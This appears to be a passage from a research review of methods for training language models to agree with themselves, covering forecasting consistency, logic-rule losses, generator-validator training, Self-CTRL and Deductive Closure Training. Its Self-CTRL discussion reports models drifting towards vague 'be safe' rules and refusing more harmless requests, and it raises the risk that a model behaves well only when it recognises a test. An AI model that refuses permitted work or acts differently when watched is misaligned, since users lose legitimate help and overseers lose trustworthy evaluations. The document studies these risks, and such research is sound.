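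*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same problem on 46 difficult science questions. All four models, GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude, got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both usually did so with high confidence. The sample is small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

These studies compare different models' answers to the same question rather than one model's answers to several related questions. But if models from different companies make the same mistakes, perhaps because they were trained on the same text, one model's answers to related questions could easily share a mistake too.

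### Consistency as a sign of good forecasts

Forecasts are a direct way to test whether consistency and accuracy go together, because researchers can measure consistency immediately and accuracy once the events have happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024) tested up to 15 forecasters built from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles and were about events after the models' training data ended.

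Like Andrews and Sarkar, they measured inconsistency as a trader's guaranteed profit. In their imaginary market, the trader moves the probabilities to new values and earns the improvement in a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The measure is therefore the guaranteed gain from the dominance theorem under a different scoring rule. For a claim with probability p and a denial with probability q, it is

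V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial 0.5, the trader makes a profit of about 0.043 and would move the probabilities to 0.604 and 0.396. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving a claim 0.5 and its denial 0.6.

The study used ten checks, each based on a different rule of probability, and calculated how strongly forecasters' violations correlated with their Brier scores. In this table, a correlation near 1 means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

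| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" compared with A and B separately | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A claim and its denial | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" compared with A and B separately | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

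Checks on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. To pass them, a model must judge how one event would affect another, as a good forecaster must. For a claim and its denial, the correlation reversed on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. The correlation of 0.92 may also be partly due to luck, because it is the highest of 40, counting those for a second measure of inconsistency, all from a small group of forecasters.

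### Why the correlation is not enough

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Greater knowledge and better reasoning could cause both, so the correlation across models doesn't show that making one model more consistent would make it more accurate.

General ability may not fully explain the correlation between consistency and accuracy. The forecasters' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, weaker than those for the combined consistency checks. Consistency may therefore be useful for choosing between forecasters, but these correlations don't show whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

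A forecaster can also easily pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gives a claim and its denial probabilities that add up to 1, and gives the same answer to every wording of a question. This forecaster would fail the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But adding more checks can't rule out every false picture of the world, because a forecaster who was certain of every detail of a consistent but invented future would pass them all.

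Models can also become more accurate without becoming more consistent. Lin and colleagues trained two small models on the correct dates and coordinates of the items in their tests. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the positions of US states rose by 69 percentage points to 96%, but its inconsistency when comparing them hardly changed. Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose on all five sets of items, but its inconsistency also rose, by about 9 to 23 points. The size of these increases is uncertain because they imply starting scores that don't match those in the main results. The models had apparently learned facts that they often failed to use when comparing two places.

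The philosophy paper *Accuracy and Coherence* argues that this kind of trade-off may be common. Beyond a certain point, changes in reasoning that make judgements more accurate often make them less coherent.

### Making one forecaster more consistent

Paleka and colleagues also tested the effect of consistency directly, with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program has a model write a related one and estimate a probability for each. It then calculates the coherent probabilities to which the trader would move and reports the new value for the original question. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and in some versions repeated the process four times on the program's own output.

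| Checks used for correction | Failed on denials | Failed on rewordings | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Denials | 9% | 17% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewordings | 44% | 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Denials and rewordings | 6% | 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Related events | 53% | 18% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting each forecast to be consistent with the forecast for the opposite outcome removed most of the contradictions between the two, but made the forecasts less accurate, as measured by Brier score. Adjusting forecasts to be consistent across rewordings of the same question made them slightly more accurate, as did a method that accounted for how each event depended on others. Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary and conclude that the correction program did not reliably improve accuracy.

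The worse score is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty for a claim and its denial, but not a lower penalty for each. If A is true and the probabilities for A and not-A change from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty for A rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while the penalty for not-A falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The total falls from 0.34 to 0.32. If a benchmark scores only the original questions, a model can lose accuracy on it even though the two answers together have improved.

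This would happen if the model answered the original questions more accurately than their denials, which is plausible because models often mishandle negation. Combining the two answers would then mix a good estimate with a worse one. A reworded question is usually about as easy as the original, so its answer is a second estimate of similar quality, and combining the two can cancel some of the error.

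Removing one contradiction also created others. After the program used denials to correct the forecasts, the share of failed checks on "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%, and the average violation over all ten checks increased by about half. The program had changed each forecast to fit its denial without adjusting the forecasts for related events. The theorem's guarantee applies only when all the probabilities in a set move together to the nearest coherent point.

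The program didn't make the forecasts fully consistent even on the check it used. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The program combines the first two and reports about 0.55 for the question. For the first rewording, it combines the last two and reports about 0.65. Repeating the process narrows the gap, but Paleka and colleagues estimated that using all ten checks would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and about $2,500 per question for four.

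### Deciding which answer to change

A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. Adjusting all the answers by similar amounts to remove the contradiction is reasonable if they are equally reliable, but if they aren't, the more reliable ones may get worse.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, warn that simply moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set can make them less accurate. They therefore fine-tuned a second language model to read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and revise them together. If one forecast relied on an old opinion poll and another on last week's, for example, such a model could give more weight to the newer poll.

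On ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, this method improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3% and reduced several measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. None of the alternatives Yuan and colleagues tried improved both consistency and accuracy as much. The second model used the contradictions to decide where to look for mistakes, but it also had the reasoning, which contains information that the probabilities don't.

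## How can a model be trained to agree with itself?

Researchers have applied self-consistency training to logical rules, to a model's judgements of its own answers, to repeated answers to one question, and to a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. Consistency usually rose, often by a lot, but accuracy on factual questions rose much less unless the researchers also supplied facts or one kind of answer was already good enough to correct another.

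### Scoring several answers together

Pres and colleagues propose adding a consistency function, written φ (phi), to ordinary training. Given n related questions x₁ to xₙ, the model answers each one separately, producing y₁ to yₙ. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Training tries to raise the average score,

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

where E means the average over all the answers the model might sample.

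Researchers define φ by choosing a relation between questions and the relation that must then hold between their answers. For example, the answers must match if the questions differ only in wording, and must be opposite if one question reverses the other's comparison.

The invented model that had learned a little about rivers answers "yes" with a probability of 90% when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and 60% when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube.

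| Danube longer? | Rhine longer? | Probability | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 54% | −1 |
| yes | no | 36% | 0 |
| no | yes | 6% | 0 |
| no | no | 4% | −1 |

The two answers conflict 58% of the time, so the average score is −0.58.

### Three ways to use the score

Pres and colleagues combine this score with an ordinary training objective, L(θ), where θ is the model's weights. L(θ) is higher when the model does better at its usual task, such as giving high probability to the correct answers in a dataset.

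The strictest form is a hard constraint, which maximizes L(θ) using only weights for which E[φ] = 0, so that the model never contradicts itself. Because the model answers the two river questions separately, it can meet this constraint only by being certain of both answers. Probabilities of 70% and 30% are coherent, but they would still produce conflicting answers 42% of the time. The constraint is hard to enforce in training, so researchers usually apply it when the model is in use, by discarding conflicting answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. In the example, the Danube would be the longer river in 84% of the remaining pairs.

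A softer form subtracts a penalty for contradictions by maximizing

L(θ) + λE[φ],

where the number λ (lambda) sets how much consistency counts. Developers can do this with reinforcement learning, using φ as the reward. In the example, the consistency term at first lowers the probability of "yes" to both questions, but it pushes much harder on the Rhine question because the model is surer about the Danube. Once "yes" to the Rhine question falls below 50%, the Danube answer starts to rise again. If nothing else intervenes, the model ends up certain that the Danube is longer.

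The training therefore favors whichever answer the model initially gave the higher probability. In this example that answer is correct, but if the model had given a false answer a probability of 90%, the same training would have raised it to 100%.

The remaining form moves the model towards the nearest consistent distribution of answers. It maximizes

L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p_θ),

where p_θ is the model's current distribution, q is any distribution that satisfies the constraint, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The nearest q in the example drops the conflicting pairs and keeps the other two in their current proportion of 36 to 6. This gives "yes" a probability of 86% for the Danube question and 14% for the Rhine question. In practice, researchers sample many answers, keep the groups that fit together, and fine-tune the model on them. Pres and colleagues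 describe Deductive Closure Training, which trains a model on the implications of its texts, as similar to one round of this method.

One round makes the two probabilities coherent, but separately sampled answers would still conflict about a quarter of the time. A second round would raise the Danube's probability from 86% to 97%, and a third to 99.9%, although the model would have learned nothing new about rivers. One way to avoid this sharpening is to have the model state probabilities and use φ to score those, so that 70% and 30% already get the full score.

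### Who judges consistency

A computer program can check some relations exactly, such as whether two probabilities add up to 1, but someone has to write the rule correctly. In one illustration, Pres and colleagues require a model to give opposite verdicts on any two claims that contradict each other. This works for a claim and its denial, but "Innsbruck is in Germany" and "Innsbruck is in Italy" also contradict each other, and a model that correctly rejected both would lose reward.

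The judge can also be a language model, even the same one that gave the answers. Pres and colleagues argue that recognising a contradiction is much easier than avoiding one. The judge is given the answers together, whereas the model that produced them was given one question at a time. In support of this, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly coherent probabilities when all the questions were in one prompt. But a judge with the same weights may share the errors that caused the contradiction. A model that mishandles double negations will probably misjudge answers that contain them. Pres and colleagues also recommend using human judges sparingly, because plausible explanations can easily persuade people.

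Judging whether answers are consistent with each other is different from judging whether they are true. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes rewarding a model when a second copy judges its answer truthful, though its author expects little improvement. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which coherence-based measures tracked truthfulness better than a language model's verdicts did.

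Another informal proposal, *Automating Consistency*, extends the check to a model's reasons. The model makes a claim and gives reasons for it. Then, without seeing the original conversation, it judges whether each reason is true and whether it would support the claim. If either answer is no, the original output loses reward. The procedure then repeats with the reasons for those reasons. For example, if a model claimed that Munich is closer to Innsbruck than Salzburg is, and cited two distances, it would have to confirm both distances when asked about them separately. *taking llms seriously as language models* suggests making coherent probabilities the aim of training, which its author considers less risky than reinforcement learning. None of these posts reports an experiment of its own.

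### Training on logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, turned logical rules into a loss. Their method, LoCo-LM, prompts the model about each fact in a rule, takes the probability of "yes", and calculates the probability that the answers together obey the rule. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

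One rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. A model breaks this rule only if it accepts that a daffodil is a flower but denies that it is mortal. Suppose the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" a probability of 0.5. The chance of breaking the rule is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, so the loss is −log 0.55, or about 0.60. Training can reduce this loss by making the model more confident that daffodils are mortal, but also by making it less confident that they are flowers.

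Calanzone and colleagues usually specified whether the first fact was true, to rule out the wrong correction. LoCo-LM's training therefore relies partly on outside evidence, so its gains in accuracy don't show what consistency alone could achieve.

The first test of LoCo-LM used Macaw-Large, an older question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The training data covered seven animals and other subjects, and the test covered 85. LoCo-LM raised the share of implications the model respected from 83% to 99%, compared with 91% for an earlier method that repaired the model's answers with a separate logic program. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered the share to 72%. About 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The logic loss made little difference once the training data included three quarters of all the facts, when ordinary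 fine-tuning and LoCo-LM both reached 98%.

They then trained Llama-2-7B with different rules. The factual score in this table is an F1 score, which falls when the model misses truths or accepts falsehoods. The best value in every column is 1.

| Llama-2-7B | Factual score | Negation | Implication | Reversed implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
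| Trained on implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Trained on both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implication had an almost perfect factual score, yet it gave a claim and its denial the same verdict 99% of the time, so training on one kind of consistency didn't produce the other. The combined training produced the best average score, well above that of the untrained 70-billion-parameter version, but reduced factual accuracy somewhat.

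After the combined training on properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, the model's factual score on 432 narrower categories not used in training rose from 0.21 to 0.72. But its consistency on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

### Making answers and judgements agree

A simpler method uses no list of rules or correct answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, had a model answer questions and then judge its answers. They fine-tuned the model on the cases where its judgment agreed with its answer, then repeated the process.

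A model that called every answer correct would always agree with itself. To prevent this, researchers sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which it then had to reject. In other tasks, they had it choose between two answers shown in random order. In both cases, the model would agree with itself about 50% of the time by chance.

Three rounds of training raised how often Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, agreed with itself from 65% to 94%, averaged over six tasks. Fine-tuning on all the cases, including those where the model disagreed with itself, had no such effect. The results for trivia questions and simple arithmetic also show how accuracy changed.

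| Alpaca-30B | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: agreement | 79.9% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Trivia: correct answers | 66.3% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Trivia: correct judgements | 65.4% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Arithmetic: agreement | 62.9% | 82.6% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Arithmetic: correct answers | 66.8% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.7% |
| Arithmetic: correct judgements | 74.3% | 86.9% | 85.4% | 82.9% |

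On trivia, which depends most on knowledge of the world, agreement rose by over 16 percentage points and correct answers by about one point. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered cases did slightly better, at 68.4%. In arithmetic, the later rounds made the model agree with itself more while its judgements got worse.

Answers improved by about 14 points on average over the six tasks after two rounds, but more than half of that gain came from one task, in which the model had to stay in an assigned persona despite a conflicting instruction. Li and colleagues attribute the improvements to filtering, since answers that pass the model's own check are more often right. The filtering works only if the model is already good enough. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, agreement rose but accuracy sometimes didn't.

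The evidence is also mixed on whether such training carries over to new cases. Li and colleagues found that it carried over to unfamiliar writing styles and question sets. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on consistent examples generalised poorly for models that apply sets of rules, and uses a reinforcement-learning reward instead.

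In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues trained small models to score possible answers in the same order when judging them as when producing them. This raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by 0.32 on average. But when Gemma-2-2B had to find a substitute for a word in a sentence, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77 while the model almost lost the ability to produce correct substitutes. A measure of how highly it ranked them fell from 17.9 out of 100 to 0.02. Two rankings can agree even when both place the right answers far below other things the model would write.

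Production and judgement scores shouldn't match exactly anyway, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct, but the first is the more common phrase. A model asked for a noble gas will rarely say "oganesson", although it should accept that answer. They therefore compare how likely an answer is when the model is asked for a correct one with how likely it is when the model is asked for a wrong one:

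adjusted score = log p(answer | asked for a correct one) − log p(answer | asked for a wrong one).

Suppose a model outputs "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 2% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson", the figures are 0.1% and 0.005%. Both ratios are 20 to 1, so the adjusted scores are equal. Training with this correction raised the correlation by up to 27 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the best earlier method. It also made the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the training also used labelled answers, so agreement wasn't the only source of the improvement.

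### Stopping beliefs from drifting

The methods so far compare different questions or tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked at what happens when a model answers one multiple-choice question many times in a row and can see its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the model's probabilities shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If θₙ is the set of probabilities after n answers, then

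E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

for any number k of further answers. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Individual answers may move the probabilities up or down, but the expected change is zero. A model that could expect to be 80% sure after five more answers of its own should already be 80% sure.

Llama-3.1-8B did not follow this rule. On common-sense questions, its average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently sampled answers, called seeds, in the prompt removed much of the drift. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which they held fixed as the target.

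The training greatly reduced the drift in Llama and in a second open model, OLMo-3-7B. This table shows Llama's accuracy and calibration error (lower is better) on three sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 61.2%, 80.5%, 78.0% | 24.6%, 12.5%, 10.7% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0%, 62.6%, 50.0% | 17.6%, 16.2%, 12.7% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2%, 80.7%, 78.0% | 12.8%, 12.6%, 19.7% |
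| Trained, five seeds | 62.2%, 80.5%, 77.0% | 15.7%, 8.5%, 6.7% |

The trained model was better calibrated than direct questioning on all three sets, without losing accuracy. Training explains only part of the improvement. On the first set, the untrained model with five seeds was better calibrated than the trained one, and with a single seed the trained model did worse than direct questioning on two of the three sets.

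Accuracy also hardly rose, as one would expect, because the loss compares a model's belief with the belief it would soon settle on, which may be wrong. Kim and colleagues state that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

### Matching descriptions to behaviour

A model can also contradict itself by describing its own behaviour wrongly. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions match its behaviour. In one conversation the model describes how it behaves, and in another it acts. The reward is higher when the description predicts the action. The training can change the description, the behaviour, or both.

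One experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and a fixed chance of landing heads. The researchers fine-tuned a model to produce realistic flips for every coin, but told it the chance of heads for only half of them. The model could imitate the other coins fairly well but could not state how biased they were. The researchers then used consistency training on 40 of these coins, rewarding the model for stating a chance of heads that matched its own flips.

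For the ten coins left out of that training, the R² between the model's stated chances and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Against the coins' true chances, R² reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had been given the true chances for all the other 90 coins. For the 40 coins used in the training, R² against the true chances rose from −0.40 (worse than always guessing the average) to 0.60.

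This is the clearest case in which agreement alone made a model's statements more accurate. It worked because the flips already contained the right information and the researchers changed only the descriptions. If they had changed the flips to fit the descriptions, the model would have become equally consistent but lost what it knew. The same approach might help with facts that a model can use but not state, if researchers know whether to trust the model's use of a fact or its statements about it.

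A second experiment tested how well Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own rules predicted which requests it would refuse. Before training, Llama refused only 36% of the requests that another model wrote to fall under its described rules for refusal. Training the descriptions raised this to 92%. Training the behaviour instead cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

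### Saying little, losing flexibility and scale

The easiest way for a model to avoid contradictions is to say as little as possible, for example by answering "I don't know" to every question. In the *Self-CTRL* experiments, models often drifted towards describing their rule as "be safe" in every situation, which was arguably accurate but too vague to predict what they would do. A model that said it would refuse every request, and then did so, would also have received the maximum score.

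To keep a model from becoming consistent by saying nothing, Pres and colleagues generally propose combining consistency training with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model may move from its starting point. *Self-CTRL* uses a fixed format for descriptions, penalises needless refusals and employs a panel of judges with different ethical outlooks, who would probably disagree about a vague rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* includes a check that the answer isn't empty. These measures can prevent empty answers, but a model can still be specific, consistent and wrong.

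Consistency may also make a model too rigid, because a good answer sometimes depends on context in ways that a rule about related questions doesn't allow for. Pres and colleagues accept that this could lower performance and call the size of the problem an open question, but argue that in high-stakes work a more predictable model may be worth some loss of accuracy. The measured losses in performance so far are moderate. In *Self-CTRL*, scores on a 200-question test of general knowledge stayed within about two points. Calanzone and colleagues judge that their models remained fluent, although Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62 with the combined rules.

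Pres and colleagues also discuss a safety risk. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They reply that a model that describes its behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee. This benefit depends on the model describing itself honestly in the situations that matter most, and the *Self-CTRL* experiments did not test deliberately adversarial situations.

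Another objection is that researchers have often built useful structure into their models by hand, only for larger, more general models trained on more data to outperform them. Pres and colleagues reply that their proposal constrains only the model's behaviour, not its architecture. They also hope that training a model on some kinds of consistency will make it consistent in other ways, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow others.

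The evidence for such a general habit is weak. Llama-2-7B learned implication but lost almost all consistency on negation, and in the Macaw experiment, training on more facts worked as well as training with the logic loss. Scale has not yet removed the problem either, as Andrews and Sarkar's results for the newest models show.

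## Can a model correct its facts by training on their implications?

Training on implications can correct some facts, but there is little evidence that consistency causes the correction. In the most direct test, Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, became about 12 percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones after training on claims it had written and labelled itself. Training without implications and contradictions still produced a gain of about 8 points. A search found no repeat of the experiment on a stronger model.

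### From a seed claim to training data

Ordinary training makes a language model assign a higher probability to the claims in a text, but not necessarily to the claims that follow from them. Everything one can infer from a set of claims is called their deductive closure. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had the model work out what follows from a set of claims and then trained it on the results.

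The process starts with a seed, a factual claim that the model writes when asked for examples. The model then writes claims that the seed implies and similar-looking claims that contradict it. The researchers put each claim, including the seed, in a separate prompt after a few labelled examples, and read the probability the model gives to "true".

A program next considers the ways of labelling each claim in the group true or false. If the seed is labelled true, its implications must be labelled true and the contradicting claims false. If the seed is labelled false, the related claims can have any labels. For each labelling that follows these rules, the program multiplies the probabilities of the individual labels, then picks the labelling with the highest product. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labelled claims. For tests of fact-checking, they also train it on the claims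 labelled false, with "false" as the right answer.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 70% to the seed "Sydney is the capital of Australia", 30% to the implication that the capital is on the coast, and 80% to the contradicting claim that Canberra is the capital. The table shows four of the eight possible ways to label these three claims true or false.

| Sydney is the capital | The capital is on the coast | Canberra is the capital | Product | Follows the rules |
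|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0.392 | no |
| false | false | true | 0.168 | yes |
| false | true | true | 0.072 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.042 | yes |

The top row contains the model's preferred answer to each question, but these answers make both cities the capital. Among the labellings that follow the rules, Sydney is not the capital in the one with the highest product. That product is four times that of the only rule-following labelling in which Sydney is the capital, so the model trains on the correct answer instead of the seed.

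The result depends on how confident the model was in the seed. If its confidence had been 95% instead of 70%, the product would be 0.057 for keeping Sydney and 0.028 for rejecting it. The program would then keep the false seed and train the model to deny that Canberra is the capital, which the model had right. With these related claims, the program keeps the seed when the model's confidence in it is above about 90%.

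The rules also treat seeds labelled true differently from seeds labelled false. Labelling a seed true fixes the labels of the related claims, while labelling it false lets each of them take the label to which the model gives the higher probability. Related claims can therefore only count against a seed. This step can make the model reject a seed it had accepted, but it cannot make the model accept a true seed to which it gives a probability below 50%.

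The method also relies on the model to recognise what a claim implies or contradicts. When Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated implications and contradictions by hand, 74 were valid. They then had the model double-check each link. This left 33 claims, and 27 of them were valid.

### How much of the gain comes from consistency

The main test used CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other things. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

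| Training of Llama-2-7B | Claims the model wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (a prompt with a few examples) | – | 71.7% |
| Seed claims only | 93 | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
| Full method | 586 | 83.5% |
| Full method with double-checked links | 313 | 83.7% |

Training on seed claims alone produced 8.3 of the 11.8 points gained by the full method. The model had written these claims itself and then rated them as probably true, so the training supplied no new facts. It may mostly have given the model practice at labelling claims. Fine-tuning on 20 correctly labelled claims from CREAK's training data raised accuracy by a similar amount, to 77.2%.

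Comparing the two versions with 586 claims gives the best estimate of what the consistency step contributes. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 6 points, which was statistically significant. The full method scored 3.5 points higher than training on seed claims alone, but that difference was not significant, and accuracy with seeds alone varied by more than that between runs. The consistency step may therefore have helped mainly by keeping bad labels out of the larger training set.

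Akyürek and colleagues also tried reconciling the answers without training. For each claim in the test, the model wrote implications and contradictions, and the label the program chose for the claim became the answer. This method scored 77.7%, again 6 points above the ordinary prompt.

In another version, the model trained on claims it had written about the same subjects as the test claims, and reached 84.5% accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, and double-checking the links between claims raised it to 85.5%. Training on poor implications can evidently make a model less accurate.

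Another test used 250 pairs of similar claims, such as that the actor Zendaya was raised in the United States and that she was raised in Scotland. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so one can also calculate from the published figures how often the model rejected both.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both labels right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
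| Seed claims only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Contradictions only | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

With the full method, the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell by 15 points, but the share in which it rejected both rose by 9. Much of the apparent gain in coherence therefore came from the model answering "false" more often. Rejecting both claims about Zendaya is consistent, since she could have grown up in a third country, but one of the two answers is wrong. Training on contradictions led the model to accept the fewest contradictions, but made it no more accurate than training on seeds alone.

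### Spreading a supplied fact

In their other experiments, Akyürek and colleagues supplied the seeds and fixed them as true. These experiments test whether a model can use a new fact to answer related questions, not whether it can find its own mistakes.

One study used MQuAKE, a benchmark that gives a model an invented change to the world and asks questions that require the new fact and at least one other fact. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten changes, Llama-2-7B answered 0.7% of the questions correctly. It answered 41.7% correctly when it first recalled related facts, combined them with the changes and then trained on the conclusions. With 1,000 changes, the best version of this method reached 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

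Many of the model's conclusions were guesses. When it was told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish form of baseball, it wrote that he was born in Finland. By the researchers' count, only about a third of the generated statements followed strictly from the new fact, though most were plausible. The MQuAKE scores are also out of date. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports 78–85% on the same part of the benchmark for Llama 3.1 trained with a newer method, although the scoring may differ.

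The method also reduced the reversal curse, the failure to answer "B is A" after training on "A is B".

| Facts in the training text | Fine-tuning: same order | Fine-tuning: reversed | With implications: same order | With implications: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 95.3% | 2.2% | 87.9% | 48.3% |
| Person, then description | 83.7% | 3.7% | 81.3% | 10.7% |
| Description, then person | 99.7% | 3.0% | 99.7% | 15.7% |

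The likely reason is that the model sometimes wrote the reversed sentence itself, which it can easily do when the original is in its prompt. It reversed 22% of the statements about parents, 43% of those that gave a description before naming the person, and only 6% of those that named the person first. Training on implications added sentences that were missing from the training text, which did not require a contradiction.

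### When a gain is guaranteed

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that training on implications cannot hurt under certain conditions. They analyse a simpler version of the method, in which the model writes a seed question and answer, uses them to write one further question and answer, and trains on an unlimited number of these until it can improve no more. This version has no consistency step, so the proof does not show what that step adds.

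The proof requires two conditions. First, whichever seed question led the model to a given question, the seed's answer must be correct with a probability of at least p\*. Second, having a correct seed in the prompt must, on average, multiply the model's chance of answering the given question correctly by at least 1/p\*. If both conditions hold, the model is at least as likely to answer that question correctly after training as before.

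After training, the model is as likely to answer the question correctly when asked directly as it was, on average, with the seeds in its prompt. Even if every wrong seed led to a wrong answer, the correct seeds would keep its accuracy from falling. For example, if p\* is 0.8 and the model gets a question right 40% of the time, a correct seed must raise this to at least 50%. The chance of a correct answer after training is then at least 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

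The requirement on seeds isn't met in subjects where the model repeats a common misconception or knows little. It applies to every seed question that could lead to the given one, so a single question that the model usually gets wrong can lower p\* a lot. If p\* were 0.3, a correct seed would have to more than triple the model's chance of a right answer.

The requirement that seeds help is not met when the seeds have little to do with the question. For example, knowing where Canberra is doesn't help a model name Australia's prime minister. The requirement is also not met when the model already does well. If its accuracy is 90% and p\* is 0.8, a correct seed would have to raise that accuracy above 100%. The guarantee therefore covers only questions that the model answers less reliably than its seeds.

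If the facts that training starts from are wrong, training can reinforce the errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Training rewarded the models for correct final answers to factual questions, but the reasoning before a correct answer often contained false statements. After this training, the models picked these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often in multiple-choice tests. For false statements about questions not used in training, the increase was 0.17 points.

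It made almost no difference whether a model had retracted the false statement before answering. Deductive Closure Training, by contrast, labels each claim before training on it, but it could similarly entrench a false claim that it labels true.

### An earlier experiment with invented authors

Two years before Akyürek and colleagues, Betz and Richardson trained small models to revise their beliefs by writing out what those beliefs implied (*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, 2022). They simulated groups of 5 to 25 authors, in which each author ranked objects consistently, as one might rank tennis players by height. They then trained a model from scratch on each group's texts.

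The models contradicted themselves although no author in their training data did. Suppose one author ranks three players from tallest to shortest as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and a third as C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A model that follows the majority on each pair therefore breaks the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Some of Betz and Richardson's models broke this kind of rule in about a fifth of the cases tested.

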